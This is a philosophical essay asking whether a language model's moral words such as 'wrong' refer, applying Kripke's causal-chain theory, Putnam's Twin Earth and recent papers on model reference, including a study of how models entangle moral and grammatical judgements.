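# Do Language Models' Moral Words Refer? Externalist Theories of Reference Applied to "Good" and "Wrong"

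## What it would take for a model's "wrong" to refer

A word refers to the thing or property it is about. "Paris" refers to a city, "gold" refers to a metal, and "wrong", if it refers to anything, refers to a property that some actions have. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over what establishes reference. Since chatbots arrived, they have also asked whether a language model's words refer. A language model is a program that produces text after training on human writing. Most of that discussion is about names and words for ordinary things, such as "apple". The question is less settled for moral words, because philosophers disagree about what "wrong" refers to when people use it, and some think it refers to nothing.

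Ants crossing a patch of sand might happen to leave tracks that spell "Breaking that promise was wrong." A woman whose brother broke a promise to her might type the same sentence to a friend, and a language model might produce it in reply to someone who has described a broken promise and asked for an opinion. The words are the same each time, but the woman has said something about her brother's act, while the ants have said nothing, even if a passer-by reads the tracks and starts to feel bad about a promise of her own. It is not obvious whether the model is more like the woman or the ants.

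Hilary Putnam's *Brains in a vat* (2012 online, first printed 1981) opens with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Putnam thinks most people will agree, on reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) adapts the case to a picnic, where ants form a pattern resembling the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about Peano at all.

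The ant in Putnam's example, which accidentally traces a likeness of Churchill in the sand, has never seen Churchill or a picture of him and does not intend to depict him. Because it lacks both a causal connection to Churchill and an intention to depict him, the example can't show which of these matters for reference. Language models do have a causal connection to human use of "wrong", since people wrote nearly all the sentences containing the word in their training text, and were writing about something. Whether models have intentions is disputed. Much of the disagreement over models' words therefore depends on whether a philosopher thinks the causal connection or the intention is the important factor.

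### What gives a word its referent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes reference as a relation between representational tokens, such as names, and objects or properties. "Wrong" is a predicate, so it would have to refer to a property rather than an object. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates the relation by contrasting a sock, which isn't about anything and can't be true or false, with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which can be true because it is about two things and how they are related.

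They also distinguish two kinds of fact that are easily confused. It is a semantic fact that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. Why it refers to him, and not to Plato or to nobody, is a question for metasemantics, the theory of what gives words their meanings and referents. For "wrong", the semantic question is which property the word picks out, and the metasemantic question is what about its use, its past or its surroundings attaches it to that property.

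Externalism is a family of metasemantic theories on which reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as history, surroundings and community. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for meaning inside a neural network to trying to explain a dollar bill's value by examining its atoms, molecules and threads. The search fails at every level because the value lies in how people treat the bill. They claim only that what goes on inside a speaker does not fix content by itself, not that it is irrelevant.

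Externalists set out to replace the theory that a speaker associates a name with a description, or a cluster of them, and that the name refers to whatever fits best, so that "Cicero" refers to the man who denounced Catiline. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke thought that most names don't work this way, though he allowed that a few do. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders, and Leverrier may have named Neptune as the planet disturbing the orbits of other planets, before anyone had seen it. But in a passage quoted in the lecture handout *Kripke's theory of reference*, a speaker who can't uniquely identify the physicist Richard Feynman still refers to him, because the name reached the speaker through a community that had passed it along from Feynman himself.

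Kripke's rough alternative has two parts. An initial "baptism" ties the name to its bearer, by pointing or by description. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each new user must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark because he likes the sound is no longer part of this chain. The case supports the view that a speaker need not know anything that singles out what he refers to, so long as he belongs to the right chain of use. The single baptism is an idealisation, as Mandelkern and Linzen note. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, holds that perceptual encounters with the bearer repeatedly ground the name after the baptism. This makes the theory more plausible for a word like "wrong", which presumably nobody introduced in a single baptism.

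In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) reached a related conclusion about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell the two apart, and in 1750 no one on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. An Earth speaker and his double could then have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", the same feelings and the same interior monologue, yet the Earth speaker's word applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", because a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what his word applies to.

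A sample and a relation determine what "water" refers to. A speaker points to the liquid in a glass and calls it water, and the word then covers whatever is the same liquid as that. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a lot of chemistry. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the definition lapses, because the speaker was assuming that it held the stuff that people around him usually call water.

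Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms, at least partly because he relies on other speakers who can recognise them. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. "Gold" works the same way, since many people wear gold but few can test it. The 1750 water story is different, because neither planet had experts to rely on at that date, and reference depended on the speakers' surroundings.

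### What reference does not require

People can use words that refer to one thing to refer to another. A guest at a party says "the man drinking champagne is a judge" and means the man by the window, who is actually drinking fizzy water. According to Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, Kripke treated such misdescriptions as cases where speaker's reference differs from semantic reference. The words refer to whoever they fit, if anyone, while the speaker refers to the man by the window. Kripke based this on the more familiar distinction between what a sentence means and what someone means by it. The handout *Kripke on Donnellan* summarizes his example, in which a remark that the cops are around the corner can amount to a proposal to leave.

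Whether the word "wrong" in a language model's output refers is a separate question from whether the model refers to anything by using the word. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about the words. Word reference is less demanding, since on an externalist account it depends largely on things outside whatever produces the word. It also implies little else about the model. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, the ability to refer would not by itself give a model intentions to assert, persuade or deceive.

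A speaker can also refer to something without understanding it or having true beliefs about it. Putnam knows little about elms, and the only substantive thing Luke believes about Peano is false, yet both refer. The same should hold for "wrong" if it behaves like these words, so a model could call every betrayal admirable and its "wrong" might still refer to wrongness. Anyone who complains that such a model has got morality wrong is assuming that it does refer, because otherwise its verdicts would be about some other subject. Conversely, matching the verdicts of the wisest person alive would not show that a model's words refer, since ants that happened to trace out true moral sentences would not be referring to anything. Scores on tests of moral judgement therefore can't settle by themselves whether a model's words refer, though they may be evidence about which property a word tracks.

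### How a model comes to write "wrong"

A language model is a very large network of numerical settings called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the network at first produces gibberish. Two stages of training change this, and they matter for reference in different ways.

In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, which predicts each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) from those before it. After "Breaking that promise was", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps a fair amount to "wrong", some to "hard" and almost none to "Tuesday". An error score measures how far the prediction was from the actual next word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. Cappelen and Dever describe the same process in a made-up network that assesses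 credit. After enough repetitions, the model writes fluent prose. Pretraining on text exposes the model only to what people wrote about broken promises, in advice columns, novels, sermons and court judgments, and never to a broken promise itself. Mandelkern and Linzen think the history behind such text may be enough for the model's words to refer.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions in a chosen manner. The developer may supply example answers for it to imitate. People or other models may also rate its replies, and further training makes replies like the better-rated ones more likely. Some developers also write principles and have the replies judged against them. Suppose a user asks whether it was all right for his brother to sell a car he had promised to lend. One draft reply calls this wrong and another says it doesn't matter. If the raters prefer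 the first, training adjusts the weights so that the model is slightly more likely to use "wrong" in similar cases.

In post-training, somebody judges the model's own use of "wrong", and the judgement changes how the model uses the word later. Pretraining lacks this feedback, since its standard is whatever word some past writer used next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests that such explicit feedback signals can ground a model's outputs in real states of affairs, even though the model still has no direct access to the world. With moral words, it is far from clear what state of affairs that would be. The raters are responding to the brother's conduct, but also to their instructions, to tone, and to their own upbringing.

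### Four answers, and four ways to fail

There are four broad answers to what a model's "wrong" refers to. The philosophers named so far were mostly not writing about moral words, so several of these answers extend their views and should not be credited to them.

1. It refers to whatever the human word refers to, because the model's use continues the human chain of use.
2. Training gives it a referent, which is whatever property the examples, ratings and principles have tied it to.
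3. A privileged property draws it in. Some philosophers hold that certain properties mark real divisions in nature ("elite" properties) and that words tend to refer to these. If wrongness is one of them, a model's word might land on it independently of human use.
4. It refers to nothing.

Inheritance is the only one of the four answers on which the model's "wrong" can't refer unless ours does. If human moral words turned out not to refer, a word anchored by raters' verdicts still could, though perhaps to something nobody would recognise as wrongness. Inheritance and training might also link the word to the same property, in which case the choice between them makes no practical difference. If they link it to different properties, we need a theory to determine which one the word refers to. Human cases offer little guidance, because children don't receive millions of corrections from paid strangers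 after they learn to talk.

A word can fail to refer in more than one way, and it can also go wrong while referring to something. One way to fail is to have no content at all, like the marks the ants make. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that models' outputs are like this, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that models can't plausibly have. If that is right, the model's sentence about the promise isn't false, because it has no content that could be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do think that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs, so their conclusion is less drastic in practice than it sounds.

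A word can also mean something without referring to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and they understood one another even though no such substance exists. Some philosophers, known as error theorists, say much the same about "wrong". On their view, the model's sentence is meaningful but not true, and the same goes for the woman's message to her friend, because the failure would be in moral language generally.

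Or there may be several candidate meanings and nothing to decide between them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example is "There is something in the boot", which concerns footwear in Canadian English but may concern part of a car in British English. They hold that the speaker's intention settles which. Similarly, every use a model has made of "wrong" might fit both "causes needless harm" and "breaks a rule that people have good reason to accept". A broken promise that hurt nobody would be wrong only on the second reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat an output that leaves its interpretation open as strictly meaningless. That seems too strong, at least for "wrong". A sentence that is true on every candidate reading could reasonably count as true, with only the others left unsettled.

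In the remaining failure, the model's "wrong" has a determinate referent that differs from ours. In another of Putnam's Twin Earth stories, pots and pans there are made of molybdenum, which people call "aluminum", and visitors from Earth would probably notice nothing. A model's "wrong" might similarly refer to being likely to get a low rating from the people its developer hired. "Breaking that promise was wrong" could then be true in the model's output and false in the woman's message, or the reverse, even though the words are identical. This is arguably the worst of the four failures for a reader, because an empty word at least doesn't inform anyone about the wrong subject. The training answer might therefore be bad news even if it is correct.

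### Why "wrong" is harder than "water"

In Putnam's story, a metallurgist could tell at once that the "aluminum" was molybdenum. Nobody has a comparable test for a model's moral words, for reasons that already apply to the human word "wrong."

Speakers who used "water" could point to Lake Michigan, and nearly all of them would have pointed to the same sort of stuff. Some moral examples get nearly as much agreement, such as torturing a child for fun, but people disagree about eating meat, abortion, and whether it is wrong to break a promise that has become pointless. Even if the examples were secure, Putnam's account would also need a relation of sameness. Chemistry worked out what makes one liquid the same as another, but moral theories disagree about what makes two wrong acts the same in the relevant respect. A utilitarian will say it is the harm, and a Kantian will say it is something about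 the will behind the act. Investigation might settle this one day, but there is no agreed method for it.

The lack of moral experts doesn't by itself prevent "wrong" from referring, since "water" referred in 1750 without any experts. But without them, reference has to depend on samples and sameness, where the case for "wrong" is already weak. A model that deferred to human authorities on morality would also have to choose among them, because churches, courts and philosophy departments give different answers.

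The causal link is also less secure for "wrong" than for "water". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states Putnam's constraint this way: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. Water rusts pipes and quenches thirst, and it was there when people learned the word. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether the wrongness of an act ever causes anything over and above the harm done and the anger felt.

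A more basic doubt is whether "wrong" refers even in human speech. Besides the error theorists, there are expressivists, who hold that calling an act wrong mainly expresses an attitude towards it. If they are right, looking for a property that "wrong" refers to may be a misunderstanding. Even philosophers who believe in such a property can't simply apply Putnam's verdict about "water" to "wrong", because when Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons rewrote Twin Earth with moral words, they found the opposite intuition.

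The existing arguments that models' words refer mostly avoid this problem through their choice of examples. Steffen Koch's defence of inherited reference, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports it, covers proper names and "paradigm terms", which are roughly words like "water" whose reference is fixed by sample cases. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, count only meaningful common and proper nouns as referring, for simplicity, so their argument doesn't cover an adjective like "wrong". Anyone who wants to extend these arguments to moral words has to say what the human word refers to, or explain why that question can wait.

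## Reference inherited from the history of human use

If a model's "wrong" refers to anything, the simplest explanation is that it got its referent the way a child's does, from people who were already using the word. Mandelkern and Linzen give the clearest version of this explanation, and several philosophers and linguists have replied to them. The debate is mainly about names and words for substances, so it helps to follow the argument for "Peano" before applying it to "wrong".

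### From Luke to the model

Mandelkern and Linzen start from the grounding problem, a common worry about language models. A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple and couldn't sort apples from oranges. Its training data is just strings of letters, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. "Apple" could as easily have been the word for a kind of boat. So nothing seems to connect the model's "apple" to apples.

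Their reply concerns what connects anyone's words to things. Suppose Luke, the logic student, first heard of Peano in a one-sentence article that made the same false claim as his text message. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was talking about, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

Luke also has trivial beliefs, such as that people around him call this man "Peano". He might infer that Peano's contemporaries called him that too. Borrowing a device from Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that both Peano and Gödel went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later. Luke would then be wrong about this too, but he would still refer to Peano.

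Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no experience of Peano and no belief that singles him out.
2. So reference doesn't require experience of a thing, true beliefs about it or an ability to recognise it.
3. What connects Luke's word to Peano is the word's history. He took it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.
4. The text that a model learns from has the same kind of history, because people wrote it and were using "Peano" to refer to Peano.
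5. If the model belongs to that community in the way that matters, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

The fourth step is their answer to the grounding problem. A model's inputs are strings with histories, and it doesn't matter that the model has no access to those histories. Luke has no access to his word's history either. If asked, he would mistakenly trace the word back to whoever discovered the incompleteness proof.

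The fifth step is conditional, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have a decisive argument that models' words refer. Their evidence for membership is that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. This is suggestive, but a system might converse in ordinary ways without being a member of the linguistic community. A sceptic could say that membership also requires a disposition to draw the inferences that other speakers draw, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that language models are good at learning connections between words. A sceptic could also say that membership requires an intention to use the word as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept externalism, but they give speakers' intentions a part in determining reference.

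Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imagined man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano.

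The Izzy case makes it very plausible that learning only from text doesn't rule out reference. It is a less reliable guide to language models because Izzy is human, and anyone who reads "Get me out of here!" will assume that someone in the chamber wants to get out. A philosopher who thinks reference depends on wanting and intending can accept that Izzy refers and deny that the model does. The same is true of a moral version of the case. If Izzy typed "It was wrong to put me in here", few people would doubt that he was talking about a wrong, even if he had never witnessed a theft or a broken promise. But he would have suffered the wrong himself, and a model's use of "wrong" isn't based on any comparable experience.

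### Cameras and tools

The models that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss take in only text. Many current models also accept images, and some act through tools, such as file search, so they are less like Izzy. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models with several kinds of input could ground their words in data other than text, but that their access to the world would still be indirect, through representations that serve some task. Human eyesight is arguably indirect in much the same way, so indirectness alone is probably not a reason to deny that the models' words refer.

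Tools make a clearer difference. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) tests whether an agent, meaning a model with tools, can work out what someone meant by a remark like "this looks like the fix discussed yesterday". The agent has to search the shared workspace, inspect candidates and rule out near misses to find the one item the speaker intended. The history of the word "fix" can't determine which fix was discussed yesterday, so for phrases like this one the agent's search can pick out a referent that inheritance can't.

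The evidence that such systems refer in the way people do is mixed. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) summarises studies of models that handle pictures and text in conversational games where players pick things out. In one study, leading commercial models departed from human patterns on at least three of four measures. In another, models failed to shorten their descriptions as people do, or to reuse expressions that had already worked. This is some evidence against the claim that models converse in ordinary ways. But a person who kept saying "the man with the tall blue hat" when "blue hat" was enough would still be referring to the man.

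Perception helps very little in fixing the reference of "wrong". A photograph may show a man taking a wallet out of a stranger's coat, but nobody could point to the part of it that shows the wrongness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Piantadosi and Hill's reply to sceptics, which is that many human concepts, such as justice, prime number and quark, aren't directly grounded in perception either. If so, a model without a camera is at no special disadvantage with moral words, and giving it a camera won't make up for whatever the history of the word leaves out. Perception can now help inheritance fix the reference of "apple", but the reference of "wrong" has to depend almost entirely on inheritance.

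### Training in place of an intention

Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether a model must intend to use words as others do for its words to refer. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that it doesn't have to. He assumes that models have no mental states, yet defends the stronger conclusion that many of the words in their output refer to the same things as ours.

In Kripke's theory, a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention. Koch takes the purpose of the intention to be continuity between earlier and later uses of a word. People ensure continuity by having the intention when they learn the word, and after that it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. In a language model, Koch argues, the design ensures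 continuity. Pretraining builds the model to apply words just as its training texts do, so a case like the aardvark can't arise. Koch admits that this is a contingent fact about present models, since a developer could train a system to depart from human use.

Koch thinks the conclusion also holds on rival causal theories. According to Gareth Evans, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch assumes that a model has no beliefs, but it has statistical data from people's texts about the words that tend to surround a name. He suggests that the name in a model's output refers to the dominant source of the information that those people had.

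He then extends this beyond names, since speakers pass on "gold" and "tiger" the same way they pass on "Napoleon", so a model can inherit these too. Following Christian Nimtz, Koch applies the claim to paradigm terms in general, not only those for natural kinds, so his list also includes "money", "woman" and "point guard", a position in basketball. Sally Haslanger has a similar view, on which the samples can belong to any "relatively objective" type, including social ones.

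The list contains no moral words. "Wrong" could be added if the acts that people point to as wrong belong to one objective type. If social types count, this condition is easy to meet, because the acts may all break rules that the speaker's community enforces. But then "wrong" would refer to different things in different communities. A relativist could accept that, but a model that learned the word from hundreds of communities would have inherited hundreds of referents.

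Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that models' words have their ordinary meanings, but thinks Koch's argument for this is needlessly controversial. He doubts that models apply words in "just the same way" as the people who wrote the texts. Models learn by building numerical representations from the statistics of a large corpus, and nobody has established that people learn like that. People also use words in ways that models can't, or that Koch declines to attribute to models, such as describing a beach ball in front of them as red, or apologising.

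Taken literally, "just the same way" is too strong, as Green argues, but Koch may not need it. Deaf and hearing people learn the word "thunder" very differently, and both refer to thunder. Only the word's reference has to carry over from the texts. Green's point about apologies is harder to set aside for "wrong", because people mostly use the word to condemn. If condemning is part of what makes a new use of "wrong" carry on the old one, then a system that condemns nothing may not be carrying on the old use, much like the owner of the aardvark.

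Green's own argument uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, an utterance that is sensitive to the grammar of its words, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. If Green uttered the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, it would still mean that the dog barks, and it could be true or false. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would contain no words, because grammar played no part in how it settled. There is good evidence that models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their standard meanings. The argument covers words like "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

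Green's account would cover "wrong" too, without anyone first having to say what "wrong" refers to. But sensitivity to grammar can't be enough. Imagine a language exactly like Swahili except that the words for "dog" and "goat" are swapped. Green's utterance would be equally sensitive to the grammar of that language. It is a Swahili sentence about a dog presumably because he picked it up from Swahili speakers. His account therefore also depends on the history of the words, and it needs an answer to Koch's question about what counts as continuing that history.

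### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues against "naïve externalism", his name for the view that a word's history is enough to give it a referent. He thinks Mandelkern and Linzen's quick argument that language models' words can refer depends on this view, though they don't explicitly endorse it. Kripke's account, by contrast, always included the speaker's intention to preserve reference.

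The objection begins with an account of explanation that Ostertag takes from Peter Lipton. On this account, someone who asks why a thing happened is asking why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. Suppose that John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that José and Maryan don't have it. We can explain why John has it and they don't by saying that he had untreated syphilis and they didn't. Only one in ten people with untreated syphilis develops paresis, so this explanation is far from complete, but it does cite a difference.

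The history of the word "water" on Earth can explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ in Putnam's story, because H2O has a place in that history and XYZ has none. But the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of H2O that people ever pointed to, drank or discussed had oxygen in it, so oxygen is involved in the history of the word just as much as H2O is. Ostertag concludes that the history can be part of the explanation of what "water" refers to, and a decent answer to one question about it, without being what grounds the reference, that is, what makes "water" refer to H2O.

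He then tries to repair the answer on the naïve externalist's behalf:

- The use of "water" traces back causally to H2O. It traces back to oxygen as well, and so does any baptism at the start of the chain.
- Ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" when H2O is present. Oxygen is present on all the same occasions.
- Chemists use the word only for pure samples of H2O and don't use it only for pure samples of oxygen. This would separate the two, but chemists ask for a glass of water like everybody else.
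- In their scientific exchanges, at least, chemists keep to pure samples. Then ordinary speakers must somehow defer to exactly the right class of uses, and a theory that has dispensed with speakers' beliefs and capacities will struggle to explain how they do it.

Even the last of these idealises what chemists do. Ostertag quotes Michael Weisberg's example of a chemist who wants warm water for a bath to keep a reaction at the right temperature. She will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but her request would mean something else in an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

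A defender could say that nobody set out to explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than any other candidate. Ostertag answers that once everyone knows the history also includes oxygen, "because it traces back to H2O" doesn't explain anything.

He seems to be right that causal history is not enough by itself. Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the qua problem. Someone who introduces a word by pointing at a glass of water is pointing at a liquid, a drink and a good deal of oxygen, and the pointing doesn't settle which of them the word names. In Putnam's account, the word applies to whatever is the same *liquid* as the sample, which excludes oxygen. The restriction to liquids comes from how speakers use the word, since the contents of the glass are the same whichever one it names.

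This problem, however, concerns how a word first gets a referent, and Luke takes over a word that already has one. He doesn't need to settle whether "Peano" stands for the man or for the man's head. His word refers to the man because the people he got it from used it for the man. The same explanation is available for a model's "water". Mandelkern and Linzen take human reference for granted when they describe a model's inputs as having histories of *referential* use. They can do so because they are asking whether models can share in human reference, not how humans came by it.

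Ostertag's deeper doubt is whether a model continues the human use of a word or merely reproduces its letters. He accepts that nothing in principle would stop models' words from referring if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to others' usage, but he doubts that either condition holds. His objection thus defeats naïve externalism but not Koch's account, which replaces the intention with something else. Whether that replacement is good enough is a separate dispute.

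The oxygen question is much harder for "wrong". When people have called acts wrong, there has usually been some harm, a broken rule and somebody's anger, and often a punishment too, so all of these are part of the word's history. If human speakers have somehow settled that "wrong" refers to one of them, or to something else, a model can inherit that referent without knowing how they settled it, as Luke does with "Peano". If they haven't, there is no settled referent to inherit, and training on more of their sentences won't produce one.

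### Words that are not names

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and natural kind terms, without warning that their argument may not cover other words. Every word has a history of use, but these histories don't all lead back to the same sort of thing. Baggio and Murphy think that "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" trace back to concepts with which people organise their knowledge, feelings and actions, rather than to entities or events. "Here" and "now" require a speaker with a location, and it isn't clear where a model is located.

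They think the treatment fails for adjectives too. In their example, John and James are hunting each other. John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and James chased John skilfully but unathletically. They hold that no single event could have all these features, and that the problem comes from looking for skilfulness at the far end of a causal chain. The example is not very persuasive, since one could simply count two chases. But "wrong" is an adjective, and it looks much more like "democracy" than like "gold", so their general complaint fully applies to it.

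Even if "wrong" goes back only to a human concept, the model's word would go back to the same concept, and one could say that it applies to whatever the concept applies to. Baggio and Murphy would reject this, because they think that people refer and words don't, and that people do so with the help of mental structures that models lack. They grant at first that the argument about "Peano" is valid within its narrow class, but by the end they deny that even "Peano" refers in a model's output. They say that Luke's message strikes us as being about Peano because our own inferences are about Peano. It is hard to see what they would say if Luke's friends knew no more about Peano than he does, since intuitively the message would still be false.

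They make a smaller objection, that models process text in pieces, and such pieces aren't the kind of thing that has a causal history. One widely used system, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But a telegram about Peano is still about him, even though a telegraph breaks his name into dots and dashes.

Baggio and Murphy want to keep judging what models write, and they worry that flatly denying any connection to the world would make it impossible to call a model's biography of Peano false. They propose to speak of aboutness. A summary of papers on electrons is about electrons because it would be about them if a person had written it, but this doesn't imply that the model refers to electrons. Similarly, a chatbot's reply about a broken promise could be about whether the brother acted wrongly, and readers could agree or disagree with it. That may be enough for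 most practical purposes, but it assumes that a person who wrote the same reply would be talking about something definite. Inheritance needs the same assumption about human moral words.

### The argument applied to "wrong"

None of these authors applies the argument to a moral word, so applying it to one here extends their views. Suppose a chatbot reads a user's account of a broken promise and produces "Breaking that promise was wrong." Can the reasoning about Luke show that the chatbot's "wrong" refers?

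The inheritance argument needs more support for "wrong" than for "Peano". No one doubts that human writers refer to someone with "Peano", or that the chain leads back to a real man, presumably named by his parents. With "wrong", people dispute both whether human writers refer to anything and whether there is anything for the chain to lead back to. One can avoid these disputes by claiming only that the model's word refers to whatever the human word refers to, if anything. That conditional claim is much safer, and inheritance could not establish more than that anyway.

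A further difficulty is that Luke can be mistaken about nearly everything to do with Peano and still refer to him, but it is less clear that someone could be so mistaken about wrongness and still refer to it. If a man applied "wrong" only to acts of kindness, and saw no reason to avoid the acts he called wrong, we would suspect that he had confused it with another word. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that using a word to refer may require drawing inferences of some kind. For "wrong", these would include the inference that there is a reason not to do the act, and that someone who did it without an excuse is open to blame. Models easily produce text of this sort, so the requirement, if there is one, is probably not an obstacle unless the speaker must also be moved by the reason.

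It is also unclear whose use of a word a model continues. Koch points out that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user during a conversation, and that its reference would then come from her and last only for that chat. With "Peano" this hardly matters, since the user's chain and the corpus's chain lead back to the same man. But a user from a strict religious community might write that it is wrong to work on a Sunday, and the chatbot might repeat "wrong" in its reply. We can't tell from the "Peano" case whether the chatbot would be continuing her use or that of the millions of people who wrote the training text.

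### Many communities in one corpus

The people who wrote a model's training text include clergymen, utilitarians, criminal lawyers and teenagers. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest in a footnote that a model might belong to many speech communities at once. If all these people use "wrong" for the same property and disagree only about which acts have it, the mixture is not a problem for reference, just as articles that make false claims about Peano are still about Peano. If they use it for different properties, the training text contains several different words with the same spelling.

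Green imagines training data in which "Aristotle" sometimes refers to the philosopher and sometimes to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He thinks the name would then be ambiguous in the model's output, referring to the philosopher in a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes and to the magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. Sometimes there may be no fact of the matter about which man the name refers to, but Green doesn't regard this as an objection, since people also sometimes speak ambiguously without noticing.

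Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" might mean a fruit or a bird. One would ask a human speaker which she meant, but with a model one can use other evidence. The neighbouring sentences may settle this, and so may the probabilities the model assigns to other words, since words for other birds should become more likely if the kiwi is a bird. One can also look inside the model, which represents each occurrence of a word as a long list of numbers that varies with the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on an early model, BERT, in which these lists formed separate clusters for the different senses of an ambiguous word.

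The same methods ought to separate "the wrong train" from "it was wrong to lie", and "a good knife" from "a good man", because the two phrases in each pair have quite different neighbours. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested something close to this, namely whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They took 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Several models did not keep the two apart, and for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence contains no errors.

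Morality mostly interfered with the other judgements, rather than the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97) and hardly varied with grammar, but its ratings of grammar, and of the price of objects in the scene, shifted with the morality of the act. Large commercial models didn't show this problem, though some smaller ones did with prices. Cho and colleagues also found a direction in the open models' internal activity that separated good deeds from bad ones. Reversing the activity along this direction made the models' judgements of grammar and price more accurate. They suspect that the overlap comes from the many uses of "good" in training text. Models without any post-training showed the same overlap, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

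This is fairly encouraging, because the moral sense stayed distinct enough for the researchers to find it and interfere with it. It is only indirect evidence about the word "good", because the rating scales explicitly named grammar and moral virtue. It also doesn't show that any word had the wrong referent. A model that marks down a correct sentence because its topic is cruel has made a mistake about grammar, but if its words inherit their reference, "grammatical" still refers to what it always did, just as "Peano" does despite Luke's mistake.

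*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that chains of use can connect a model's words to their referents, but argues that they don't explain how context selects among the many things associated with a word, or how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Explaining that requires looking at the model's numerical states. On this view, the history of use provides the candidates, and context picks one through those states.

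That works for kiwis and knives because the different senses appear in different contexts. Rival moral uses often don't. Someone for whom "wrong" stands for causing needless harm and someone for whom it stands for breaking God's law will both write "It was wrong to steal the old man's pension", perhaps with identical sentences on either side. Sometimes the contexts do differ, because one of them goes on to write about suffering and the other about sin, and a model may then represent the two uses differently. Those representations would show which writers a given "wrong" resembles, but it would take a theory of the human word to decide whether the writers were referring to different properties. Plumbers and poets, after all, write about water in different ways but refer to the same stuff. If the moral writers do refer to different properties, a user who asks a plain question, with no hint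 of any moral tradition, gives the model no basis for favouring one group of writers over another. Green's remark that there may be no fact of the matter would then apply to some of the most ordinary moral replies a chatbot gives.

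## Whether reference needs intentions or deference

Even if everyone who wrote a model's training text used "wrong" for the same property, on Kripke's account the model would take over that reference only if it intended to keep it. In Kripke's example, a man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" has no such intention, so when he says that Napoleon is asleep, he isn't talking about the emperor.

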